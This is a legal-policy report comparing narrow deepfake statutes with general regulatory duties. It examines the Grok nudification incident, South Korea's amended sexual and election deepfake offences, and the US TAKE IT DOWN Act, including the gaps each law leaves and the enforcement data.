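# Harm-by-harm AI laws compared with general duties: what each leaves uncovered

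## Narrow statutes, general duties and the Grok incident

Legislatures respond to harms from artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Some pass a narrow statute, which names one kind of harm and forbids or regulates defined conduct around it. These statutes often cover deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. South Korea has such laws for sexual and election deepfakes, and the United States has the TAKE IT DOWN Act against intimate images, real or AI-made, published without the consent of the person shown. Other legislatures impose a general duty, which requires companies to take reasonable or proportionate steps against a broad class of risks without listing every harmful act. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act work largely this way.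 The two approaches can coexist, and much of the dispute among lawyers is over which to rely on when a new tool causes a harm that legislators did not anticipate.

Lawyers debated the choice between narrow statutes and general duties for speeding, theft and trade practices long before AI. That literature supports fairly definite predictions about where each kind of law will leave a gap, meaning a harm, actor, act or service that resembles what the lawmakers had in mind but that the law does not cover.

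### How the two are built

A narrow statute covers a specified type of content, act, actor and state of mind, and sometimes only a specified period. To create a sexual deepfake offence, for example, drafters have to decide which pictures count as sexual (nudity only, or underwear too), which acts count (making, keeping, threatening to share, sharing), who can commit the offence (the user, the platform that carries the picture, the company whose software made it) and what the offender must have known or intended. A law on election deepfakes may also apply only for a set period before polling day. A new harm that fails any one of these conditions falls outside the statute, and an amendment that widens one condition leaves the others unchanged.

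A general duty specifies who owes it, the standard of care, the risks it covers and who enforces it. The standard is deliberately flexible, so "proportionate" steps can differ between a start-up and a platform with millions of users, and can become more demanding as a risk grows. The law must be more precise about who owes the duty, because companies need to know whether it applies to them. Legislatures therefore define a regulated service, and that definition works much like an element of a narrow statute. The covered risks are also narrowly defined if the legislature ties the duty to particular crimes. Gaps in a general duty tend to come from these definitions of services and risks.

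Suppose an app lets people upload a photograph and see the person in different clothes. A man uploads a picture of a colleague, asks for transparent lingerie, keeps the result on his phone and tells her about it. His country has a narrow statute that makes it a crime to share an AI-made image of a real person naked, knowing that the person did not agree. He knew she had not agreed, but lingerie may not count as naked, he shared nothing, and the statute does not apply to the company behind the app. If he had posted a nude fake to the office chat, the statute would have worked well, since the police would need little more than the post and her word that she never agreed. Parliament could amend the statute next year to cover creating such images and images of people in underwear. The statute would then cover what he did, but not a fake recording of her voice.

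If the country instead has a general duty, services on which users share content with one another must take proportionate steps against image-based sexual abuse. Atelier returns each picture only to the person who asked for it, so the duty does not cover the app. If the company adds a public gallery, the duty applies, and its breadth helps because the regulator can examine the whole feature without classifying each picture. The regulator must then decide whether Atelier's filter, which blocks requests for "naked" but allows "lingerie", is a proportionate step. That means collecting documents, hearing the company's answer and perhaps defending the decision in court, all while the app stays on sale. The colleague may get nothing, since a fine goes to the state.

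### Where theory puts the gaps

Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as an order to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the difference by timing, which is separate from how detailed the law is. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when someone judges the case. A general duty can start as a standard and become close to a rule once a regulator publishes a code of measures that will satisfy it.

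Detail has a cost when the world changes. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, are the usual source for the point that detailed rules go out of date faster than general ones. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, build on it and turn the choice into a sum. With the other influences held fixed, the lawmaker picks the level of detail *s* that makes the following as large as possible:

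N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

Here N is how often the law applies, V the average value of the law each time it does, ω the rate at which the law goes out of date, F the one-off cost of writing it and C the cost of deciding each case. A more detailed law guides people better and makes cases cheaper to decide, but it costs more to write. At the best level of detail, the gain from adding a little more, summed over all the cases, equals the extra drafting cost. The law should become more specific as N rises, because the drafting cost is spread over more cases, and more general as ω rises, because each added detail loses value sooner.

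Sexual deepfakes are very common, which favours a precise rule, but the tools for making them change quickly, which favours a standard. Fon and Parisi find that the model gives no general answer when both frequency and the pace of change increase. The theory therefore shows the drawbacks of each choice for AI harms, but not which is better.

Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, explain why better drafting cannot remove every gap. They call a law complete only if it specifies every harmful act without ambiguity, which a law that must apply to everyone for years cannot do. Some laws describe a bad outcome but leave open which acts are covered, as the law of civil wrongs does with damage to property. Others, such as criminal codes, name the acts but miss some. General duties are incomplete in the first way and narrow statutes in the second.

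Pistor and Xu use a German example to show how a closed list of offences can fail to cover a new harm. In the late nineteenth century, some households connected themselves to the power lines without paying. The criminal code defined theft as taking an asset from another person's possession, and the Reichsgericht, the German supreme court of the time, held that electricity was not an asset. It acquitted, because extending the offence by analogy would have broken the principle that there is no punishment without a law. In 1900 the legislature added a provision on the taking of energy. In England in the 1990s, an appeal court likewise refused to reason by analogy from the electricity cases when people had used telephone lines fraudulently. New York chose a wider offence, "theft of services", which covers unpaid rides on public transport as well as power. This moves from a closed list towards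 open-ended law, and they note the worry that people may not know in advance exactly what such an offence forbids.

They also say that legislatures should fill the gaps where acts are easy to standardise and punishment after the fact would be unfair, and that courts should do so where acts are too varied to standardise and change is slow enough for case law to keep up. In their view, regulators do best where change is too fast for the legislature and a court would act too late, especially when the harm is widespread, because a regulator can investigate and change its rules without waiting for a victim to sue. Mass-market image tools fit that last description fairly well.

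A legislature can also write a list that ends in a catch-all. *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) treats this as a distinct form of law. Its example is a ban on leaving a "dog, cat, or another pet" unattended in a parked car. A judge may decide that a rabbit is a pet by asking what animals people ordinarily keep at home. The judge may not add an alligator out of sympathy for the animal, or excuse a dog owner who had a good reason. The catch-all therefore extends the law only to things that share what the listed items have in common. Applied to Atelier, a ban on nude and sexual images "and the like" might well cover the lingerie picture, but it would not cover the cloned voice.

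Listing specific harms may also weaken protection against the harms left out. *Loopholes*, by Chung and Fortnow, models an argument some American founders made against a Bill of Rights, that naming some rights would weaken the unnamed ones. Under some conditions, the lawmaker in the model does best to list no rights, even those it knows about, and adding a statement that the list is not exhaustive does not change this result. The paper is about rights against government, so it applies to AI law only by analogy, but a company that reads a long list of forbidden uses has some reason to treat an unlisted use as allowed.

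The US Congress faced the same choice in 1914, when it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business conduct. As the US Supreme Court recounted in 1972, Congress considered listing the "unfair methods of competition" it meant to forbid, but rejected the idea. According to the FTC's policy statement on unfairness, it did so because any list would quickly go out of date or leave loopholes for easy evasion. Congress instead left the agency to identify unfair practices, subject to review by the courts. In 1934 the Supreme Court accepted that the forbidden methods therefore need not be defined in advance, and that new practices would be judged as they arose.

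Later events support the opposite prediction, that general duties are vague, costly to apply and slow to enforce. *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* (Averitt, 2024) observes that unfairness has long been hard to define more precisely and that this has created difficulties. The breadth of a general duty can also alarm the legislature that granted it. According to a later FTC account, Congress barred the agency from using unfairness in new rules to restrict advertising and did not reauthorise it for fourteen years, after which the agency dropped most of its rulemaking and built a tighter test based on injury to consumers.

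Parchomovsky and Stein also describe the usual drawbacks of standards. People can't be sure what a standard permits until a court or agency has ruled, and the ruling may settle little beyond its own facts, so cautious people give up harmless conduct as well as harmful. Each case is also expensive, which matters more when there are many. Criminal law consists almost wholly of rules, partly to give people notice and partly from distrust of a state that could decide afterwards who was a criminal. This is why most narrow deepfake statutes that carry prison terms are so exact, and a legislature that wants prison as the penalty has limited freedom to write them less exactly.

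### Who favours which

*The Deepfake Challenge*, a summary of policy analyst Dean W. Ball's work for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, makes the case for targeted laws. Ball wants US states to hold users liable after the fact for spreading particular kinds of deepfake, such as non-consensual sexual images or fakes of political candidates. Ball argues that such laws are easier to enforce because they address a demonstrable harm. Advance requirements on developers and platforms, in Ball's view, may demand what the technology cannot deliver, which would burden firms while giving an illusion of safety. Ball expects incremental progress rather than a solution.

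This depends on finding the user. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that it fails because the people who make sexual deepfakes are very hard to identify and usually have no money to pay damages. In the United States, Section 230, a federal statute, also shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The article would therefore turn to the companies that build the tools and apply product liability, under which a manufacturer answers for an unsafe design. This would cover any generator that lets people easily, anonymously and untraceably make sexual images of identifiable individuals. The duty would come from courts applying existing doctrine, unlike a British or European regime with a regulator, but both rest on the idea that the maker can prevent the harm at source and profits from the product. The article admits that political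 deepfakes may fall outside the duty, since political speech has strong constitutional protection.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, rejects both new narrow statutes and new regulatory schemes. He argues that fraud is still fraud when someone commits it with AI, and that courts can apply the existing general law of civil wrongs, contract and crime to new cases one at a time. Technology-specific laws, in his view, age badly and can become too broad as well as too narrow. His example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law of the 1980s. In 2021 the Supreme Court warned that the government's reading of the act would have made it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook. The weakness of Dickinson's approach is that courts mostly act after the harm and only when somebody sues, the same limit that led Pistor and Xu to favor regulators.

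### Four tests

Four tests can help compare a criminal offence with a duty to assess risk. Coverage is whether the law reached a new harm as it actually appeared, including the people and services that produced it, and whether it needed an amendment to do so. Speed is measured by the dates of the first public reports, the first official action, the first new binding rule and the first penalty. A general duty already in force should lead to official action sooner than a criminal offence, but it may well take longer to produce a penalty.

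Loopholes are ways around a law that covers the harm on paper, such as depicting someone in a swimsuit instead of nude, or using a private app instead of a public feed. Whether critics can fairly blame lawmakers for a loophole, or for any other gap, depends largely on whether it was predictable. A gap is predictable if, before the harm occurred, anyone could have seen it by reading the law or somebody had pointed it out publicly.

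The last test is how a law interacts with other laws. A duty tied to a list of crimes covers only the crimes on that list. Two regulators may investigate the same conduct, or each may leave it to the other. Courts can also narrow or strike down a statute that conflicts with a higher law, as US courts do under the First Amendment when a law restricts speech too broadly.

### The Grok incident

In December 2025 and January 2026, one product tested several of these regimes at once. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X, formerly Twitter. According to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports emerged in late 2025 that users were prompting Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children, and that the photorealistic results were spreading on X. The prompts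 could be as short as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". A statute that defines prohibited images by nudity would cover the result of the second prompt but might not cover the result of the first.

Grok had become a nudification tool, software that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexualised one. Dedicated nudification tools already existed, but Grok was attached to a social network, so users could make these images and share them on the same platform.

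The best-known figure for scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, which estimated on 22 January 2026 that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days. LexisNexis' *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026), a reposted news story, gives the number without the method, so it is safest to treat it as an order of magnitude. It is also not a count of crimes, since "sexualised" is broader than most legal definitions. Even so, if one image in a thousand had led to a complaint, police would have had 3,000 cases from a few days' use of one product. Liability for individual users, the remedy Ball prefers, would be hard to enforce at that volume.

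X changed Grok on 14 January, two days after Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation and twelve days before the European Commission opened its own. X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok would also stop generating images of "real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire", but only in places where that is illegal, so it could still generate them wherever national law had not banned them.

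The change also bears on the worry that companies cannot meet advance duties. Within weeks of the first reports, X said that it had put technological measures in place. This suggests that a company running its own generator could have had some of these limits from the start, though it does not prove that the measures worked and is little evidence about image models that anyone can download and run at home. Simmons & Simmons expect Ofcom to ask why X did not build the measures into the original design.

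The law treats Grok inside X differently from Grok on its own. xAI also offered the chatbot as a separate app and website, where a picture can go only to the person who asked for it. Ofcom, as quoted by Simmons & Simmons, says a chatbot counts as a user-to-user service, and so falls under the Online Safety Act, if it lets users share what it generates with other users, even when the chatbot is only one part of a larger platform. Grok on X clearly met that test. Whether a standalone chatbot meets it depends on whether the app itself has a sharing function, which also decided the Atelier case. If someone made a picture in an app without one and then posted it to X, X's duties would have applied only once it was posted.

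## South Korea: sexual and election deepfake offences, amended one gap at a time

South Korea deals with sexual deepfakes mainly through Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. The National Assembly added the article in March 2020, months after the "Nth room" scandal, in which men had used chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram to extort sexual images from women. The Assembly rewrote it in October 2024, after a second Telegram scandal, over deepfakes. An article of the election law bans realistic AI-made campaign material in the 90 days before a vote.

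### The 2020 offence and its two gaps

The 2020 text covered anyone who edited, combined or altered a photograph, video or recording of a person's face, body or voice into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame, if they did so against that person's will and for the purpose of distribution. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $37,000). Distributing a fake carried the same maximum, even if the person shown had agreed to its creation.

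Most of these elements are broad. The article does not mention AI or require a realistic result, it covers voices, and its test of "sexual desire or shame" can cover a picture of someone in lingerie. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a women's policy foundation in Gyeonggi Province, cites Han Min-kyung's research on 124 first-instance judgments, in which crude composites far outnumbered convincing deepfakes.

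The 2020 text was weak because it required proof of purpose. The man in the Atelier example, who shared nothing, could have been convicted only if prosecutors proved that he meant to distribute the picture. Han found that this requirement often decided whether a defendant was guilty, and that courts interpreted it strictly.

The article also did not cover people who only watched. Two years before the second scandal, Jo and Jang, in *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished*, reported that viewers of adult deepfakes were escaping prosecution. They quoted a lawmaker, Kim Seung-su, who wanted rules on possession, purchase and viewing, and a police official who thought legislators had not discussed deepfakes enough. Legislators could have copied the offence they created in May 2020, which made it a crime to possess or view real footage that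 someone had filmed or shared illegally. Both gaps were therefore predictable from the text of the article, and the press had already reported the gap on viewing.

### The Telegram cases of 2024

In May 2024 the broadcaster JTBC reported on what became known as the Seoul National University case. According to 백 and 박, two graduates had made about 2,000 sexual deepfakes since July 2021 and posted them in dozens of Telegram rooms. They had 61 victims, including 12 women from the same university. In August a similar case emerged at Inha University, and on 25 August a list of schools with suspected victims spread online. By 6 September the education ministry had counted 617 victims in schools, including 588 pupils and 27 teachers.

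Making the images took no skill. The Korea Times (2024) described a Telegram room where bots (automated accounts that answer users' messages) turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The first two pictures were free, and each later one cost $0.49 in cryptocurrency. The room had nearly 227,000 users on 21 August.

Police began a special crackdown on 28 August and the government formed a task force two days later. In September about 6,000 women protested in Seoul. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) records their slogan as "Punish creators, distributors, and viewers alike". The amended law took effect on 16 October, seven weeks after the crackdown began and just under five months after the JTBC report. That was fast for a legislature, but it came about two years after the public warnings of 2022. In the meantime, police could still use the 2020 offence against people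 who had shared their fakes, as many of the suspects in the Telegram rooms had.

### What the amendments changed

| Conduct | Until October 2024 | From 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual fake | Only for the purpose of distribution; up to 5 years or 50 million won | No purpose needed; up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing it | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
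| Distributing it online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing it | No offence in Article 14-2 | Up to 3 years or 30 million won |
| Threatening someone with it | Special threat offence covered filmed or photographed material only | At least 1 year; at least 3 if the threat forces the victim to act |

The change in the first row closes the Atelier gap, and the one in the fourth meets the protesters' demand. The change on threats matters because a blackmailer can use a fake much as he would a real picture. Two further amendments in December 2024 dealt with enforcement. Since June 2025, police have been able to work undercover when the victims are adults, not only when they are minors, and courts have been able to confiscate the proceeds.

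The wider offence also covers some images that fall outside the law on child sexual exploitation material, which carries heavier sentences. South Korea's Supreme Court (대법원, 2025) considered pictures that combined a real child's face with an unknown woman's naked body. It held that such a composite does not show a real child taking part, but may still qualify as a representation clearly recognisable as a child if it depicts sexual acts. These pictures did not qualify, so the acquittal on that charge stood and the defendant was guilty under Article 14-2 instead. Before October 2024, someone who only viewed such a composite would probably have broken neither law.

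백 and 박 identify two gaps that remain after the amendments. Article 14-2 applies to material made from an existing photograph, video or recording of the victim, so it may not cover a sexual image of a recognisable person that a model generates without any source picture. They expect more offenders to use this method to avoid the law. The article also does not cover a post that places a woman's ordinary photograph and personal details beside a stranger's sex video so that people take the stranger for her. This is because nobody has altered the photograph or the video, though the harm to her may be just as great.

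Some lawyers think the 2024 text goes too far. According to 백 and 박, Jeong Kyung-hwan wants clearer definitions of sexual material, of the kinds of editing that count and of how identifiable the victim must be. Jeong also notes that several people often contribute to one fake, with different degrees of blame. The purpose requirement had limited the offence to people who meant to spread an image. Without it, a teenager who makes one picture and shows nobody commits a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. The argument for accepting this is that the victim cannot know whether the picture will stay private, and that prosecutors usually cannot prove an intention to share until the maker has shared it.

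### What the police figures show

The table's figures up to October 2024 come from 백 and 박, who took them from police announcements. Figures for the following year come from The Korea Herald (2025) and Moon's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025). The 2026 figure comes from ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), which summarises a newspaper report.

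| Period | Reported cases | Suspects caught | Teenagers among suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 78 | 65.4% |
| 2022 | 160 | 85 | 61.2% |
| 2023 | 180 | 120 | 75.8% |
| 1 January to 25 October 2024 | 964 | 506 | 81.2% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | just over 1,400 | 61.8% |
| January to July 2026 | – | 419 | – |

The amendments cannot explain the 2024 jump in reports, which began before they took effect. Police received 1.85 reports a day before the crackdown and 12.66 a day in its first four weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the rate peaked at 17.57 a day in the second week of September and fell to 2.86 a day by 18 to 25 October, just as the new law took effect. The jump most likely happened because the scandal and the crackdown led victims to report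 fakes that already existed.

The later figures are harder to interpret because the law changed what police could count. Someone caught only for viewing a deepfake would be counted in the 2025 total but not in the 2023 one, and police told The Korea Herald that the wider law partly explained the increase. The totals combine makers, sharers and viewers, so without a breakdown by clause it is unclear how much of the increase came from the wider law. The lower share of teenagers in 2025 could mean that police were catching more adult viewers, or that the wave of school cases had passed.

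Low police figures can also mislead. Police reports rose by only 15% between 2021 and 2023, while the number of sexual deepfakes that the Korea Communications Standards Commission, the online content regulator, told services to remove or block rose from 1,913 to 7,187. Many victims probably saw little point in going to the police. The arrest rate for sexual deepfakes in 2023 was 48%, far below the rate for other digital sex crimes, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). Police made about 120 arrests a month in the year to October 2025 but about 60 a month in early 2026, a fall that might reflect deterrence or a shift in police priorities.

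The figures show that police are using the offence, but not whether it prevents abuse. Repeated surveys asking people whether they have been victims would be better evidence. In November 2024 the education ministry surveyed 2,145 pupils, and 2.8% said that someone had used their image in a sexual deepfake. Repeating that survey some years later could show a trend.

Children under 14 are too young for criminal liability, whatever the offence. They made up 78 of the 411 teenagers whom police caught up to late October 2024.

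### The 90-day election rule

In December 2023 the National Assembly added Article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act. From 90 days before election day, it is illegal to make or spread AI-generated audio, images or video for campaigning if they are hard to distinguish from reality. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won. Before then, campaigners may use such material if they label it. Several US states restrict election deepfakes only for a set period before a vote.

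This offence differs from Article 14-2 in almost every element. It requires a realistic result, so an obvious cartoon falls outside it. It does not require a victim or a lie, so on its wording a candidate who publishes a flattering deepfake of himself commits the offence. Labelling the deepfake is no defence during the window, as the prime minister reminded campaigners in April 2026.

The National Election Commission recorded just under 400 unlawful deepfake posts around the April 2024 general election. For the presidential election of June 2025, it made 10,510 deletion requests. The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* puts the figure for the local elections of 3 June 2026 at 10,319 a week before the vote. These figures also depend on how hard officials search, and one fake that many people repost can lead to many requests.

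Criminal cases are much rarer than deletion requests, at roughly one for every 320. By election day in 2026, police had caught 51 people in 32 deepfake cases, out of 4,191 election suspects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. In practice, the rule works mostly through takedowns, backed by a criminal penalty. The commission can act on a post without finding its author, which is useful because election deepfakes matter most before the vote.

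The window does not cover deepfakes released before it opens. OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) describes the first candidate reported to police, in early February, over a misleading deepfake video. The window did not open until 5 March, so the authorities must have relied on other rules, such as the labelling duty or the ban on false statements.

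### Bot operators, tool makers and the AI Basic Act

Both offences are aimed at people who make or spread particular images, and a Telegram bot operator partly fits that description. Article 14-2 counts selling or providing a fake as distribution, so an operator who returns a fake nude for $0.49 appears to commit the for-profit offence. Selling fakes was already a crime, but the amendments increased the penalty, and the minimum sentence is now three years.

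Article 14-2 has no clause on supplying a tool, so to convict someone who writes a nudification app but never handles the pictures, prosecutors would have to show that the developer knowingly helped with a user's crime. Police took this approach with Telegram in 2024, when they opened a preliminary inquiry into whether the company had aided the production and distribution of sexual deepfakes. The European Union has since chosen to ban nudification tools directly.

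Tools seem to have become more important since legislators wrote the offence. 백 and 박 cite Cho Hye-min's study of 152 first-instance judgments, in which 22.6% of the fakes came from people commissioned online, 13.8% from phone apps and only 1.3% from Telegram bots. But court cases lag behind practice, and by August 2024 a single bot room had 227,000 users.

Even a clear ban on tools would be hard to enforce against foreign suppliers. Police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 58%, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). An official at the content regulator said overseas sites rarely comply with removal requests and that there is no practical way to compel them. The regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block a page, but the image stays online elsewhere.

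The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is South Korea's first general AI law. Developers and providers must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label realistic synthetic sound, images and video. Fines can reach 30 million won, but the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, which comes closer to a general duty.

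Neither requirement does much about sexual deepfakes. Labels help little because the user of a nudification app already knows the image is fake, and the woman pictured suffers much the same humiliation if viewers know it too. Image models that can turn a photograph into a nude need far less computing power than the threshold for the risk duty. The act may help more with election fakes, where deception is a large part of the harm, at least when the supplier is a company that Korean regulators can reach.

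## United States: intimate deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Virginia passed the first American law on intimate deepfakes in 2019, about two years after sexual deepfakes of real people began to appear online, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act became law only in May 2025. It makes publishing these images a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them once the person shown asks. The criminal ban took effect at once, but the removal duty did not start until 19 May 2026. The Grok incident fell between those dates, so the Act applied to people who posted images but did not yet oblige X to take them down.

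### How the state laws differ

By June 2026, 48 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026). That count overstates protection for adults because it includes states that ban only AI-made images of child abuse. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 46 states in January 2026, of which only 18 had laws covering deepfakes of both adults and children. All 50 states also criminalize sharing intimate images without consent, according to the victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg, but those laws cover deepfakes only where the state defines an image broadly enough to include them.

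Kadri and West's *Deepfake Torts* surveyed all 50 states in 2025 and found criminal punishments, civil remedies and mixtures of the two. California in 2019 and Illinois in 2023 let victims sue but created no crime, while Texas, New York and Minnesota created criminal offences. Tech Policy Press' *US States Struggle to Define Deepfakes and Related Terms* also contrasts New York, which amended its criminal code, with a New Hampshire bill that treats a sexual deepfake as fraud and a California one that treats it as an invasion of privacy. A victim who can only sue must bring the case and first find the person responsible, and Kadri and West say civil suits deal poorly with problems such as anonymous creation and mass distribution.

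State criminal laws differ in the intent prosecutors must prove. Virginia requires intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, while New York requires intent to harm the victim's emotional, financial or physical welfare. Someone who posts a fake to amuse his friends could fall outside both laws. Texas's 2023 offence did not require intent to harm, but it covered only video made to deceive, so it excluded fake photographs until the legislature widened the law in 2025.

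State laws also differ on who is identifiable and what is intimate. In New York, information displayed with the picture can identify the victim, so a headless nude with a woman's name under it may count. In Virginia, the test is whether viewers can recognise her by her face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic. New York's list of intimate parts covers naked genitals, the pubic area, the anus and the female nipple, while Virginia's also includes exposed buttocks and breasts. A fake of a woman in a thong could therefore be a crime in Virginia and lawful in New York. Rosen (2025) recommends that legislators mix broad and narrow language so that a statute clearly covers deepfakes but still applies as the technology changes, avoid elements that are too hard to prove, and always cover threats to release an image.

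### The federal offence and the removal duty

For a fake of an adult, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires proof that the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Prosecutors must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that the depicted content is not a matter of public concern. They must then show that the defendant intended to cause harm or that the publication did cause it. This harm requirement is easier to prove than its equivalents in Virginia and New York, because a defendant who only wanted to amuse his friends still commits the federal crime if the person depicted suffers psychological, financial or reputational harm.

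The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Threatening to publish a fake in order to intimidate, extort or distress someone is a separate crime, with a maximum of 18 months when the victim is an adult.

The Act defines a digital forgery as an "intimate visual depiction" that was made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. The crude composites common in South Korean court files would mostly fail that test. Congress took the definition of an intimate visual depiction from a 2022 law that lets victims of leaked images sue. The definition covers uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus and the adult female nipple, along with sexually explicit conduct and some images of sexual fluids.

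The removal duty is a notice-and-takedown rule, which requires a platform to remove material after someone reports it. It applies to "covered platforms", which are public websites and apps that mainly carry content from their users, or that regularly publish or host non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice with the image's location and a statement of their good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies".

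The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a breach of this duty as a violation of one of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The law covers a narrow subject, but Congress did not need to create a new regulator to enforce it because the FTC already had general powers.

### The Grok images, clause by clause

The Act does not punish making an image. Someone who used the Grok app to undress a colleague in a photograph and kept the result committed no federal crime, and neither would the man in the Atelier example unless he threatened to post the picture. South Korea closed this gap fourteen months before the Grok incident. In the United States, a victim must rely on her state's law. The Texas offence, for example, covers producing a fake as well as distributing it.

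Users of X often asked for the images in public threads, where Grok's own account posted the result. Whether such a user "published" the image is unsettled. Prosecutors could argue that the user knowingly caused its publication, but a defendant could reply that he only wrote a request.

The bikini images mostly fall outside the Act, however many people saw them. A swimsuit covers the body parts in the definition, so a picture made with "put her in a bikini" is not an intimate visual depiction, while one made with "remove her clothes" usually is. Whether transparent fabric leaves a body part "uncovered" is open to dispute. Prosecutors might also argue that some clothed images show sexually explicit conduct, because a federal appeals court accepted in a 1994 child-abuse case that an image of a minor's genitals can be lascivious even when they are covered. Applying that reasoning to an ordinary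 swimsuit picture of an adult would be a bold extension of it.

The Act also does not make it an offence to supply a tool. Any liability for xAI would come from publishing the images, since its own chatbot's account posted them. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress, explains that Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges. The Act has a defence for those who only provide access to a network, but a company that owns or controls the system that committed the violation cannot use it. Knowledge would be harder to prove. Prosecutors normally have to show actual awareness of the material, though courts sometimes accept evidence of "willful blindness". By early January 2026 xAI must have known in general what users were doing with Grok, but it is much less clear that this counts as knowing about any particular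 picture that Grok generated and posted automatically.

The Act also may not cover fakes sent in private messages. It does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that the word ordinarily means making something generally known. A court could therefore hold that a man who sends a fake of his ex-girlfriend only to her employer, by direct message, has not published it. One federal court treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing under a different section of the same communications statute, but an appeals court affirmed the result on other grounds. If a judge found the word ambiguous, a long-standing legal principle would favour the defendant.

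The duty to remove copies is also limited, because it covers only identical copies that the platform knows about. This suits the older problem of many people reposting one leaked photograph. Grok, however, could make a new image from the same source photograph in seconds, with a different pose or outfit, and each one would need its own notice. Cropping or recompressing a picture may also be enough to stop it being identical. Platforms can use software that recognises slightly altered images, but the Act does not require them to.

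The removal duty probably covers fakes, but this is not certain. The Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the offences for real images add the word "authentic", which would be pointless if the general term already excluded fakes. However, the Congressional Research Service points out that the criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal provisions mention only the former. A court might infer that Congress meant the removal provisions to cover authentic images alone. X or another platform could raise this argument in its defence, along with Section 230, which the Act does not expressly set aside for the removal duty.

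These gaps were predictable. The Act's text plainly omitted the making of deepfakes and the tools used to make them. The Congressional Research Service raised the doubts about private messages and fakes on 20 May 2025, the day after the president signed the Act. In August 2025, four months before the Grok incident, Kadri and West suggested liability for those who enable the creation of deepfakes.

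### Prosecutions and letters

James Strahler, a 38-year-old from Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he stalked several women, sent them threats and used AI to make images of them in sex acts, some with male relatives. He also made images of boys from his community. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. Publishing a fake of an adult carries at most two years, so the other crimes almost certainly account for most of the sentence.

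The new offence nonetheless filled a gap in this case, because Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes. Local police had charged Strahler with misdemeanours and released him, but he continued. The federal offence took effect between his first arrest and his arrest by the FBI.

Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relays a report by the newsletter Court Watch that federal prosecutors had won three cases involving nudified or otherwise manipulated images by July 2026. Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch doubts that the Act will work as well in more isolated cases involving a classmate, colleague or former boyfriend, and gives Grok users as an example. Federal prosecutors choose a limited number of cases, and a serial offender with thousands of files is an easier choice than someone who posted one picture. The Justice Department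 has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported in June.

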